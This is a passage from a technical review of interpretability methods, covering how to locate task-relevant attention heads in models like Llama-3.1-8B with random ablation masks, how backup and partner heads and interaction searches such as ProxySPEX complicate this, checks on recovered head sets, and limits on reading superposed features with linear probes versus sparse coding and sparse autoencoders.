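Layers are an obvious way to group heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so switching off one layer's heads at a time takes 32 probes, and halving within five positive layers takes another 25. The total is 57, compared with 77 for groups of 20, but each of the first 32 probes switches off 32 heads, slightly more than the estimated limit for GSM8K. The universal heads in the first two layers would also have to stay on, or those layers would always test positive.

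Layers make good groups only if the active heads are spread among them. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined which heads of Qwen3-1.7B help retrieve information from long texts. Within a layer, only a few heads contributed much, which suits halving, but these heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. If five active heads are placed at random across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that no two share a layer is 73%. If they are all in the deeper half, it falls to 51%. Random groups avoid this problem because they separate heads from the same layer.

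Tan and colleagues patched every head individually, rather than screening whole layers, to find those that act directly on the answer. They then looked for earlier heads that feed into these, and repeated this step until they found no new ones. For long-text retrieval, this took about two rounds. They used each result to choose which connections to test next, so they also found heads that affect the answer only through other heads.

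## Parts that interact, and checking the recovered set

The additive model fails when heads interact, for example when one head compensates for another that is switched off. Sparse masks rarely reveal such interactions, so a search can return an incomplete set of heads even when its readings look normal. It can also return heads that seemed important only because of which masks or questions happened to be sampled. The searcher should therefore test the set before making claims about it.

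### Backups and partners

Suppose that removing heads A and B together lowers accuracy by 30 points. Three different patterns can produce this loss.

| | Only A off | Only B off | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −15 | −15 | −30 | 0 |
| Partners | −30 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Backups | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

The interaction between two heads is the change from turning both off, minus the sum of the changes from turning each off alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the three patterns ADDER, AND and OR gates. In its experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected paths for different functions that the model needs.

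Partners, which are heads that matter only together, are fairly easy to find because switching off either one produces the full effect. Backups, which can each replace the other, are much harder to find. Switching off just one has no effect, so even testing every head one at a time misses both.

Backups occur in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is turned off, a later layer appears to take over its function. The repair is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much each head directly contributed to the score of the correct next word, and how much that score fell when the head was ablated. For many heads in later layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. If other heads compensate for half of a head's effect, finding that head takes about four times as many probes.

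Removing the main heads first makes their backups much easier to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had identified three main heads and eight backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, meaning a random backup ranked above a random other head 60% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Comparing each head's role before and after removing the three main heads raised the AUC to 0.94.

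A searcher can apply the same idea by repeating a mask search with the dominant heads off in every mask. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without L15H13 and L16H21 is only about 43%, so each mask should turn off fewer other heads, perhaps 10 instead of 20. The method still can't find two heads that back each other up completely, because the original search returns neither of them.

Some circuits seem to have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After removing the circuit found in each model, a second search with the same gradient method found almost nothing that could do the task. The search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections, or one that can only be found with different examples or a different score.

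### Why sparse masks miss pairs

When q is 2%, a mask switches off both heads in a given pair with probability 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. With 100 masks, the chance that this happens at least once is 4%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 7,500 masks. Balancing the masks equalises how often each head is off but not how often two heads are off together, so it hardly helps. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and a mask of 20 heads contains only 190 of them, so even a perfect design would need 2,757 masks to include every pair once.

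The number of possible pairs is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Identifying ten active terms among all single heads and pairs takes about 168 bits, compared with 43 bits for five single heads and 78 for ten. If every yes/no reading gave a full bit of information, 169 probes could be enough.

When two heads back each other up perfectly, the reading changes only if both are off. If each mask switches off 2% of the heads (q = 2%), even a noise-free reading gives at most 0.005 bits of information about which pair it is. Identifying one pair among 523,776 takes 19 bits, so it requires at least 3,700 masks. The minimum falls to about 750 masks at q = 5% and to 24 at q = 50%, but a language model can't function with half its heads off.

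### Writing the reading as a sum over sets

We can describe interactions exactly by adding terms to the additive model. Let S be the set of parts that a mask switches off. Without noise, the accuracy is

y(S) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ + …

The sums run over the single parts, pairs and larger sets that lie entirely within S. Here w₀ is the intact model's accuracy, wᵢ is the effect of removing part i alone, and wᵢⱼ is the interaction between parts i and j. With a term for every possible set, the formula has 2ᴺ terms and can fit any readings. The additive model keeps only w₀ and the single effects.

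These terms are sensitive to noise. Calculating one pair's interaction directly takes four readings: with neither part off, with each off alone and with both off. For a set of five parts it takes 32, and the error is √32, or 5.7, times the error of a single reading. *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions, therefore uses the Fourier form of the same sum:

y(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

Each set T has one coefficient, F(T), which is added to a reading if an even number of the parts in T are off and subtracted if an odd number are. When the masks switch off a random half of the parts, the searcher can estimate F(T) by flipping the sign of the readings in which it is subtracted, then averaging all the readings. The error shrinks as the number of probes grows, whatever the size of T.

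Suppose heads A and B are perfect backups for each other, so that accuracy is 80% when at least one is on and 50% when both are off. The constant is then 72.5, each head's coefficient is 7.5, and the pair's coefficient is −7.5. With only A off, the sum is 72.5 − 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 80. With both off, it is 72.5 − 7.5 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 50.

Each of the two heads now has its own coefficient, although switching off either one alone has no effect. When half the heads are off, A's partner is also off half the time, so switching off A lowers the score by 15 points on average. When q is 2%, the average drop is only 0.6 points, which is far too small to detect with a few hundred masks.

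### How SPEX and ProxySPEX limit the search

SPEX adapts the sparse Hadamard transform, an algorithm that finds the few large coefficients without trying every set. The masks follow a regular pattern that divides the coefficients into groups, and a transform of the readings gives the sum of each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one. To identify it, the searcher repeats the masks with the status of some parts reversed. Reversing part j changes the sign of every coefficient whose set includes j, so the sign changes show which parts are in the set. The searcher then subtracts the identified coefficients, which leaves more groups with only one unknown large coefficient, and repeats the process.

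The original algorithm failed on every problem that *SPEX* examined, so *SPEX* modified it considerably and left the theory for later work. *SPEX* applied the modified algorithm mainly to inputs, to find which words of a text jointly affect a model's answer. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modified algorithm needs about 20,000 probes to find interactions of up to five features among 100 words or other input features.

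Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many probes for equally accurate predictions. It relies on a hierarchy among interactions. If a set of features has a large coefficient, the smaller sets within it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, when they took a set with a large coefficient and removed one feature, the remaining set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. The method has four steps:

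1. Run the model with many random masks, each of which hides about half the features.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the readings. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original readings if that improves predictions for readings left out of the fit.

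The pair of backups shows how a tree captures an interaction. The tree first splits the readings by A. It predicts 80 if A is on, and if A is off it splits again by B, predicting 80 if B is on and 50 if B is off. To get the coefficients, the method starts at the last split, where the average is 65 and half the difference is 15, so B has a coefficient of 15 when A is off. When A is on, the constant is 80 and B has no effect. Averaging the two branches gives a constant of 72.5 and a coefficient of 7.5 for B. Subtracting the A-off branch from the A-on branch and halving the result gives 7.5 for A and −7.5 for the pair, as before.

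The tree splits on A because A has an average effect of its own. If accuracy depended only on whether the number of heads turned off was odd or even, neither head would have an average effect, and splitting on either one first would not improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with ten interactions of five features each and no smaller interactions.

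On four datasets of texts and images, ProxySPEX predicted readings about 15 to 25% more accurately than the Lasso. Butler and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the variation in readings that a method predicts correctly under masks it hasn't seen. The Lasso stopped improving as they added masks, while ProxySPEX kept improving, which suggests that the Lasso's errors came from leaving out interactions and not only from having too few masks.

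They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n features, a range based loosely on compressed sensing. For 1,024 heads, even the low end of that range is 20,480 masks, twenty times as many as a full pass.

They made a search over heads feasible by taking only three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, which gives 96 candidates and 4,560 pairs. Each of 5,000 masks switched off about 48 heads, or half of the candidates, so a given pair was off together in about a quarter of the masks. Each mask removed less than 5% of the model's heads, and they scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate. The readings came from 120 multiple-choice questions on American history, and each mask took about 1.7 seconds on one processor.

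The model answered more of the 111 test questions correctly when the researchers removed heads based on ProxySPEX's predictions than when they used the Lasso's. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in late layers than in early ones. The approach misses interactions between heads in distant layers because those heads are never candidates in the same search.

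### Additive and interaction searches compared

Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off the top five heads each method returned. The last three columns show the change in score, in points.

| Method | Probes | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Balanced masks and Lasso | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
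| Balanced masks and Lasso | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

With 300 probes, the Lasso did practically the same damage as ProxySPEX did with 500, although the Lasso searched more than ten times as many heads. But the two searches were too different for a fair comparison. ProxySPEX had an advantage because it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain both dominant heads in Bair and colleagues' numbering. It had a disadvantage because it used only a tenth of the 5,000 masks that Butler and colleagues used for the same number of heads.

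The score also favours simple methods, because the two dominant heads have large individual effects and any method that finds them does well. The comparison supports Bair and colleagues' view that finding dominant heads doesn't require modelling interactions, but it doesn't test whether their method misses backups. Fitting the Lasso to the same 500 readings over the same 96 heads would have shown how much the interaction terms add.

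### An independent search in three models

Quirke tried random masks on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using six families of 25 questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times, and facts as a control. Each reading was the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

As a baseline for the masks, Quirke first removed each head individually. He ranked the heads by selectivity, which is the loss on the target family minus the largest loss on any other family, and took the top five. He judged these sets cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. Two sets did broader damage, and three failed. For instance, removing the arithmetic set in Mistral caused a loss of 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on another family. Some of the 13 also did considerable damage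 outside the target family. Removing the dates set in Llama caused a loss of 1.21 nats on dates and 0.72 on another family.

Quirke ran 256 balanced masks with 32 heads off, and then 1,024 masks with 8 heads off, to reduce interference from the other heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, both designs switch off each head eight times, four times as often as Bair and colleagues' masks for GSM8K. He recovered the effects from the 256 masks with orthogonal matching pursuit, allowing 20 nonzero effects per family. Using the masks, he found the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen and the top digits head in Llama, but not all the sets of five.

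One explanation is that the effects are not always concentrated in a few heads. In every case he examined, Quirke found that removing the selected set was unusually damaging compared with removing random sets. In several Llama and Mistral cases, however, he also found many heads whose removal did mild harm, instead of a few active heads and many inactive ones. Sparse recovery then has no clear set of active heads to find, and small errors determine which heads make the top five.

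### Checking a recovered set

The table lists six checks on a set of five heads, with the number of runs each needs after a search with 150 masks.

| Check | Runs | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | 2 | The heads matter only for the questions used in the search |
| Matched random sets | 19 | Removing any similar heads would do as much damage |
| Repeat with new masks | 150 | The draw of masks decided which heads won |
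| All 31 subsets | 31 | Some heads contribute nothing, or their effects don't add up |
| Four other tasks | 8 | The heads serve many tasks or a question format |
| Prediction of unseen masks | 50 | The estimated effects change when other heads are off |

The total is 260 runs, more than the search itself takes, but still only a quarter of a full pass over Llama-3.1-8B.

The searcher measures the damage on held-out questions, which played no part in the search. With 400 of them, the standard error of the drop is about 3 points. Some of the held-out questions should also differ in form from the search questions.

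In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested five models that had to copy a website's name or address from a record. They selected 20 heads per model and trained a linear probe on the heads' outputs to recognise when the model was copying from the record. The probes were almost perfect on held-out data, but they also responded every time to the same question without any record, so they were reacting to the wording. Keeping only heads that passed a wording test removed this error in three Qwen models but not in two Gemma models.

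Removing five random heads shows how much damage to expect by chance. The random sets should come from the same layers as the selected heads, because some layers are more sensitive than others. In Bair and colleagues' control, removing the selected heads did far more damage than removing random ones.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compares the selected set with five random sets in each test. If the selected set is no different from the random ones, it still has a one-in-six chance of being the most damaging. With 19 random sets, that chance falls to one in twenty. Using few random sets also makes the estimate of their spread unreliable. In one of Xu's tests, the loss for the selected set was 36 standard deviations above that for the random sets, which Xu attributes mainly to the random sets happening to give very similar results.

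In OLMoE-1B-7B, Xu selected heads that tended to be active together and passed a statistical test against random groupings. Removing them improved the model's predictions, so the heads weren't necessary even though the pattern was real. The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the score used. In Pythia 1B, removing the selected heads had a larger effect than removing random ones, by 52.5 standard deviations in the score of the correct word but only about 2 in the overall loss. Xu suspects that later parts of the model compensated for much of the damage.

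If a search returns an inactive head by accident, that head has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in the top five when the search is repeated with new masks, so heads that appear both times are probably active. Using new questions as well guards against selecting heads that matter only for one particular sample of questions.

Two searches can both succeed even if their results overlap little. Kadir and colleagues compared a ranking based on individual removals with a greedy search that accounts for the heads already removed. The two methods agreed on only three to five of the 20 ranked heads, but removing either set did equal damage. When several sets do the same damage, the searcher can conclude that each one matters but can't identify any one of them as the support.

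Five heads have 31 nonempty subsets, few enough to test the model with each one removed. Removing one head gives its single effect, and removing two gives their pairwise interaction once their single effects are subtracted. With 400 questions per run, an interaction has a standard error of up to about 5 points, and less if every run uses the same questions.

Quirke applied this check to his selected sets. Removing all five arithmetic heads in Qwen made the model fail on 10.0% more prompts. Removing only L23H12 made it fail on 9.2% more, and removing the other four did no harm. In all three models, the loss on arithmetic and digits from removing five heads together was 5 to 24% smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Adding the separate losses is therefore a reasonable approximation for these sets, at least in log-probability, which, unlike accuracy, has no floor.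 But Quirke chose heads that have effects on their own, so his sets couldn't include two heads that fully back each other up.

A head can appear specialised even if many tasks depend on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it examined. One of them, L15H18, directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences to be completed with the right name. Someone who looked only at addition could easily mistake it for an addition head. None of the three is among the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the same model, so removing the known universal heads from the results would miss all three.

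Whether a set appears selective can also depend on the score. Removing Qwen's arithmetic set lowers log-probability by 0.36 nats on arithmetic prompts and by at most 0.05 nats on any other family, so the set is clearly selective by that score. It is not selective when scored on exact answers, because removing it causes failures on 10.0% of arithmetic prompts but on up to 17.5% of prompts from another family.

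Choosing heads by selectivity alone has the opposite risk. L16H21 and L15H13, the two heads that read the numbers in Llama's calculations, are missing from Quirke's arithmetic set for Llama-3-8B. L16H21 ranks first for clock times, and L15H13 appears in the dates set. Both were probably excluded because they were too useful for related families. Ranking heads by damage and reporting selectivity separately is safer.

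The searcher can check the recovered set by using the estimated effects to predict accuracy under new masks, then running those masks. Ordinary 2% masks are a poor test because they rarely include the recovered heads. By the earlier estimates for GSM8K, even knowing the effect of a 28-point head exactly would explain only about 9% of the variation in accuracy between such masks.

A better test switches off each recovered head in about half of the new masks, along with 15 to 20 random others. The same head would then explain about half of the variation. If its effect is much smaller in these masks than when it is off alone, either it interacts with other heads or the accuracy is too close to zero to show the full effect. Even these masks rarely switch off both members of an unknown backup pair, so good predictions don't rule out such a pair.

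### What a passed check licenses

If removing the heads lowers the model's score on held-out questions more than removing matched random sets does, the searcher can claim that the heads are necessary, in the sense that the model scores lower on questions of this kind without them. Small losses on other tasks support the claim that the heads are selective relative to those tasks. Consistent results across repeats support naming individual heads, and accurate predictions support the estimated sizes of their effects.

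None of these checks shows that the heads are sufficient, and the heads that Bair and colleagues found were not. The checks also don't show what a head does. It might perform the calculation, pass on a number or help to write the answer.

Being able to read information from a head doesn't settle this. Quirke could identify a question's family from the selected heads' outputs with 76 to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Information about the task is therefore available in many heads that may not matter for it.

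Quirke's most demanding test was to copy a head's output from one prompt into another. If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. He tried this with L0H0, the leading head for clock times in Qwen. Removing L0H0 makes the answers worse, and restoring its original output within the same prompt reverses 82% of the damage.

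Copying the head's output from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.21 nats. As a control, Quirke copied the output from a prompt that required the same operation as the target, and the increase was 1.34 nats. The head therefore passed on something about the other prompt, but not specifically the instruction to add. In seven other cases where restoring a head or set repaired most of the damage, copying its output also failed to transfer the computation.

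Quirke ran the full test with controls in only about 8 of the 15 pairings of model and computation family, and only on selected attention heads. Several heads together, or another part of the model, might carry the instruction.

The test may also be too insensitive. A similar intervention, adding a known task direction to Qwen's activations, raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is the harder condition the heads were tested under. In a small model trained to add and subtract, such an intervention did override the prompt, but in only one of three training runs. Nobody has shown that the test can detect a transferable instruction in the attention heads of a real language model, so a negative result doesn't prove that there is none.

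## Reading active features from a layer's activations

A researcher looking for the features that are active on one input has only one measurement per neuron in the layer, for instance 4,096 in total. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features that can be active at once and still be identified depends strongly on the recovery method. Linear probes that have to work on every input need far more neurons than the best nonlinear methods do.

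### Storing a feature and reading it

Suppose a layer has d neurons and represents m features, of which at most k are active on any one input. Garg and colleagues write the activations as Az, where z lists the feature strengths and column j of A is the pattern of feature j. This is the additive equation without noise, with d in place of M, m in place of N, and A as the design that training produced.

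Interpretability researchers often assume that layers store features in this way, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. Garg and colleagues split it into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are Az. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) can read each feature's strength to within some error ε.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The feature "cat" adds its strength to the first neuron, and "happy" adds its strength to both. The second neuron gives the strength of "happy", and the first minus the second gives the strength of "cat". These two probes are exact even though the patterns overlap, because each probe gives zero on the other feature's pattern.

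Now add a third feature, "rain", which adds 1 to the second neuron only. The pattern for "happy" is the sum of the other two patterns, so any linear probe that gives zero for "cat" and zero for "rain" also gives zero for "happy". A linear probe therefore can't read "happy" accurately, even though the layer represents all three features linearly. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations still identify it, because equal activations mean "happy" and a single nonzero activation means "cat" or "rain", depending on the neuron.

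### Why linear probes need more neurons

If the researcher may use any recovery method, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough for a well-chosen A. This is the classical result of compressed sensing. Linear programming then finds the right z by choosing the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activations.

Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m linear probes are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, however the patterns and probes are chosen. Both results require the probes to work on every input with at most k active features, where the strengths are between −1 and 1 and ε is fixed.

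The proof that k² log m is enough uses each feature's own pattern as its probe, with all patterns scaled to length 1. Applying probe i to the activations gives the strength of feature i plus interference. Every other active feature j adds interference equal to its strength times the overlap between patterns i and j. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, k active features can add at most ε of interference.

The largest overlap between random patterns is the coherence of a random design, about 2√(ln m / d). It is small enough if

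d > 4k² ln m / ε².

The square appears because the result, like guarantees based on coherence, allows for the worst case, in which all k overlaps add up. The number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so for a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Garg and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for superposition.

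The proof of the lower limit has to cover probes that differ from the patterns, as in the example with "cat" and "happy". It starts from an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Without interference, the other entries would be zero and the table would have rank m. But all the responses pass through d neurons, so the rank can't exceed d. A theorem by Alon implies that if d is below roughly (k²/log k) log m, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k.

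One such entry is harmless because the probe can tolerate an error of ε. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each group. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of pairs, there must then be so many interfering pairs that at least one probe responds too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates only k features whose responses share a sign pushes the probe's reading past ε, even though the probe's own feature is off.

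Adding a threshold to each probe doesn't remove this limit. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, when the probe only has to give a higher reading for "on" than for "off". A bias or an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't help. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder could help.

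### A layer with 4,096 neurons

We can compare these conditions by setting all the unknown constants to 1 and using natural logarithms. With 4,096 neurons and a million features, k ln(m/k) stays within the number of neurons for up to about 545 active features. For linear probes, the sufficient condition, k² ln m, allows about 17 and the necessary condition allows about 38, so under these assumptions the true limit is between those two numbers.

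Doubling the number of neurons would raise the first limit from 545 to about 1,220, but would raise the limit for linear probes only from 17 to 24. The number of features matters less. With ten million features instead of one million, the limits would be about 405 and 16.

These figures only illustrate the scaling, because the real constants aren't 1. When ε is one half, which is enough to distinguish a feature at full strength from an absent one, the proof's guarantee for linear probes covers only up to four active features. For nonlinear recovery, the Lasso's threshold for Gaussian designs gives 143 active features instead of 545.

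### Typical inputs instead of all inputs

The k² requirement comes from inputs whose active features all push the same probe in the same direction. Such inputs may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the patterns at random. The contributions to the interference now have random signs and mostly cancel, as the correlations in a random design do. Without noise, every reading is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

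d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of neurons needed is now proportional to k instead of k². With ε at one half and δ at 1%, 4,096 neurons are enough for 26 active features, compared with the four that the proof for all inputs guarantees. If the activations are noisy, less of ε is left for interference, so the same neurons are enough for fewer active features.

| Recovery with 4,096 neurons and a million features | Condition on d | Active features |
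|---|---|---|
| Any method, every input, constant 1 | k ln(m/k) | 545 |
| Lasso, random patterns | 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1 | 143 |
| Linear probes, every input, necessary, constant 1 | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 38 |
| Linear probes, every input, sufficient, constant 1 | k² ln m | 17 |
| Linear probes, every input, sufficient, ε = ½ | 16k² ln m | 4 |
| Linear probes, typical inputs, ε = ½, δ = 1% | 8k ln(200m) | 26 |

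On typical inputs, linear probes and nonlinear methods need numbers of neurons of a similar order, but linear probes are worse at reading weak features. Halving ε quadruples the number of neurons a linear probe needs, whereas linear programming recovers weak features exactly if the activations contain no noise. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a single feature of strength 1 makes the worst-affected of a million inactive features appear to a linear probe to have a strength of about 0.08. A real feature with a strength of 0.05 would rank below some of these false ones. A method that first identifies the strong feature and subtracts its pattern avoids this problem.

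The guarantee assumes that the patterns are unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa notes that features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar patterns, which helps a probe in ordinary texts but could cause errors in a text about Christmas in July. The assumption is therefore least safe for the unusual combinations that a researcher may most want to detect.

Vompa tested the theory in simulations of 512 to 4,096 random features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. A bell-curve approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. The simulations didn't involve a language model, and Vompa states that it is unknown how much language models rely on this kind of accessibility.

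### What a single pass misses

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the labelled examples of each feature that linear probes usually require. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of units, most of which are zero on any one input. Its decoder contains one pattern per unit, and these patterns form the dictionary, an estimate of A. Its encoder estimates the strengths in a single pass by computing one weighted sum of the activations per unit and applying a threshold.

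Sparse coding uses a dictionary too, but solves a new Lasso problem for every input. A common algorithm for this, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. In each round, it computes the difference between the actual activations and those predicted from its current estimates, uses that difference to adjust all the strengths together, then shrinks them towards zero. This typically takes 100 to 300 rounds, and a strength that has become zero can become nonzero again in a later round.

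The repeated comparison helps when patterns overlap. Suppose the patterns of features 1 and 2 have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activations' match with pattern 2 is 0.6. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 0.5, the match is 0.5. The match is higher when feature 2 is off, so no threshold on it can work. FISTA finds that feature 1 explains the first set of activations almost completely, which leaves almost nothing for feature 2 to explain. A trained encoder could learn a weighted sum for feature 2 that ignores pattern 1, but when there are more features than neurons, it can't ignore every other pattern, so some other features still affect the sum.

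The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap, the difference between the strengths the encoder returns and those found by solving the problem separately for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse solution for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a theorem that an encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinear step can't close the gap, even where the sparse problem is solvable according to compressed sensing theory.

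Matching pursuit is a compromise between one pass and full sparse coding. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, it picks one feature at a time, but it never revises an earlier estimate. If both features in the example are active, with strengths of 1 and 0.5, it estimates feature 1 at 1.3, because it counts part of feature 2's pattern as feature 1, and then estimates feature 2 at 0.32. FISTA adjusts both estimates and comes close to the true values if the penalty is small.

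### Wrong patterns or a weak encoder

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, measured how much of an autoencoder's error comes from its encoder and how much from its dictionary. They generated artificial activations from random patterns, so they knew the true features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training and only with features from the second half in the main test, so a method that had merely learned which features go together would fail. They scored recovery by the average correlation between each true feature and the unit that tracks it best, where 1 is perfect.

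When FISTA was given the true patterns, its score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of neurons passed about 2k ln(m/k). With that factor of 2, the illustrative limit of 545 active features falls to about 246. Autoencoders levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 in the same simulations, even with more neurons. FISTA with the true patterns still scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations with up to 10,000 features. A classifier using its estimates was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, so the activations contained the necessary information.

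But a researcher doesn't have the true patterns. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran a version of sparse coding that learns its own dictionary by alternating between estimating strengths and updating patterns. With up to 500 features, this version led to 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. In a test with 100 features, 10 of them active, its recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two types of autoencoder improved only slightly with more data, and a third got worse. But with 10,000 features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored only about 0.3.

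To separate errors caused by the encoder from errors caused by the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery scores hardly improved, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, because most of the learned patterns pointed in the wrong directions. The researchers conclude that the dictionary is the main bottleneck.

The TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths, is an exception that shows the encoder matters too. With 100 features, it learned about 90% of the patterns well, and FISTA with that dictionary scored 0.87. Yet only 49% of the units that its own encoder activated corresponded to active features. With 5,000 features, this advantage disappeared, and only 3% of the TopK units were correct, which is above the 0.2% expected from guessing but far too low to identify the active features.

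These results suggest that anyone who already has a large autoencoder would gain little by running an iterative method on its dictionary. Better inference helps once the dictionary's patterns are nearly right, but no method in these experiments learned them well for 5,000 features or more.

### Tests on real activations

Researchers can't compare the features recovered from a real model with the true ones, so they use indirect tests. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets, such as reviews and news articles, on the activations of two small language models. Each classifier took as input either the raw activations, the output of an autoencoder, or the strengths that sparse coding found with its own dictionary.

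| Average accuracy | Raw activations | Autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its average advantage over the raw activations is less than 0.2 points for either model, too small to matter to most users. The comparison also didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, so it didn't test whether sparse coding handles new combinations better in a language model, as it did in the simulations.

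Vompa used another test for iterative encoders. It replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction from 32 active units and measured how much worse the model performed. One encoder repeatedly corrected the strengths of all its units and kept the 32 largest, and another used matching pursuit. The models were Qwen3-4B, which generates text, and CLIP, which processes images. The table shows the increase in loss, so lower is better.

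| Encoder | CLIP | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One pass (TopK) | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Joint correction, 4 rounds | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Joint correction, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.020 | 0.041 |

In CLIP, both iterative methods cut the damage by roughly half or more. In Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut it by more than half, while joint correction made no difference with 4 rounds and made it worse with 16. Vompa attributes the difference between the models to the strengths of their features, which are more even in CLIP. In Qwen3-4B, the strengths fall off steeply from a few enormous values, and matching pursuit removes those first.

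The reconstructions in Qwen3-4B all explained about 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the increase in loss differed by a factor of three. A high share of explained variance therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has captured what the model uses. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of iteration because every encoder was trained together with its own dictionary, so matching pursuit may simply have led to better patterns.

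### The unknown k and A of a real layer

Whether linear probes are good enough for a layer of 4,096 neurons depends on whether a typical input activates ten features, a hundred or a thousand. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that this sparsity is unknown in real activations, as are the concepts and their number. Experiments on toy networks demonstrated superposition in 2022, but the researchers set the sparsity themselves, so the results don't give k, the number of active features, for a language model.

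The number of active units in a sparse autoencoder doesn't reliably show how many features are active. In a TopK autoencoder, the designer sets the number of active units, which was 32 in Vompa's tests. Other types don't fix the number in advance, but it can still be far from the number of active features. In the simulation with 5,000 features, ten of them active, one type activated about 120 units and another about 300. Each found only one or two of the ten.

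Even with perfect recovery, k would depend on how strong a feature must be to count as active. Vompa's results for Qwen3-4B suggest a few very strong features and many weak ones, though these strengths come from learned dictionaries. Counting only the strong features would give a small k, and linear probes might read those features well. Including the weak ones raises k and requires a smaller ε.

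The geometry of A is just as uncertain. Vompa cites earlier findings that the activations of language models do not point in all directions equally, as random patterns do. Measuring the overlaps between an autoencoder's patterns gives only limited information, since the patterns may be wrong. Overlapping patterns can also still be readable, as the example with "cat" and "happy" shows.

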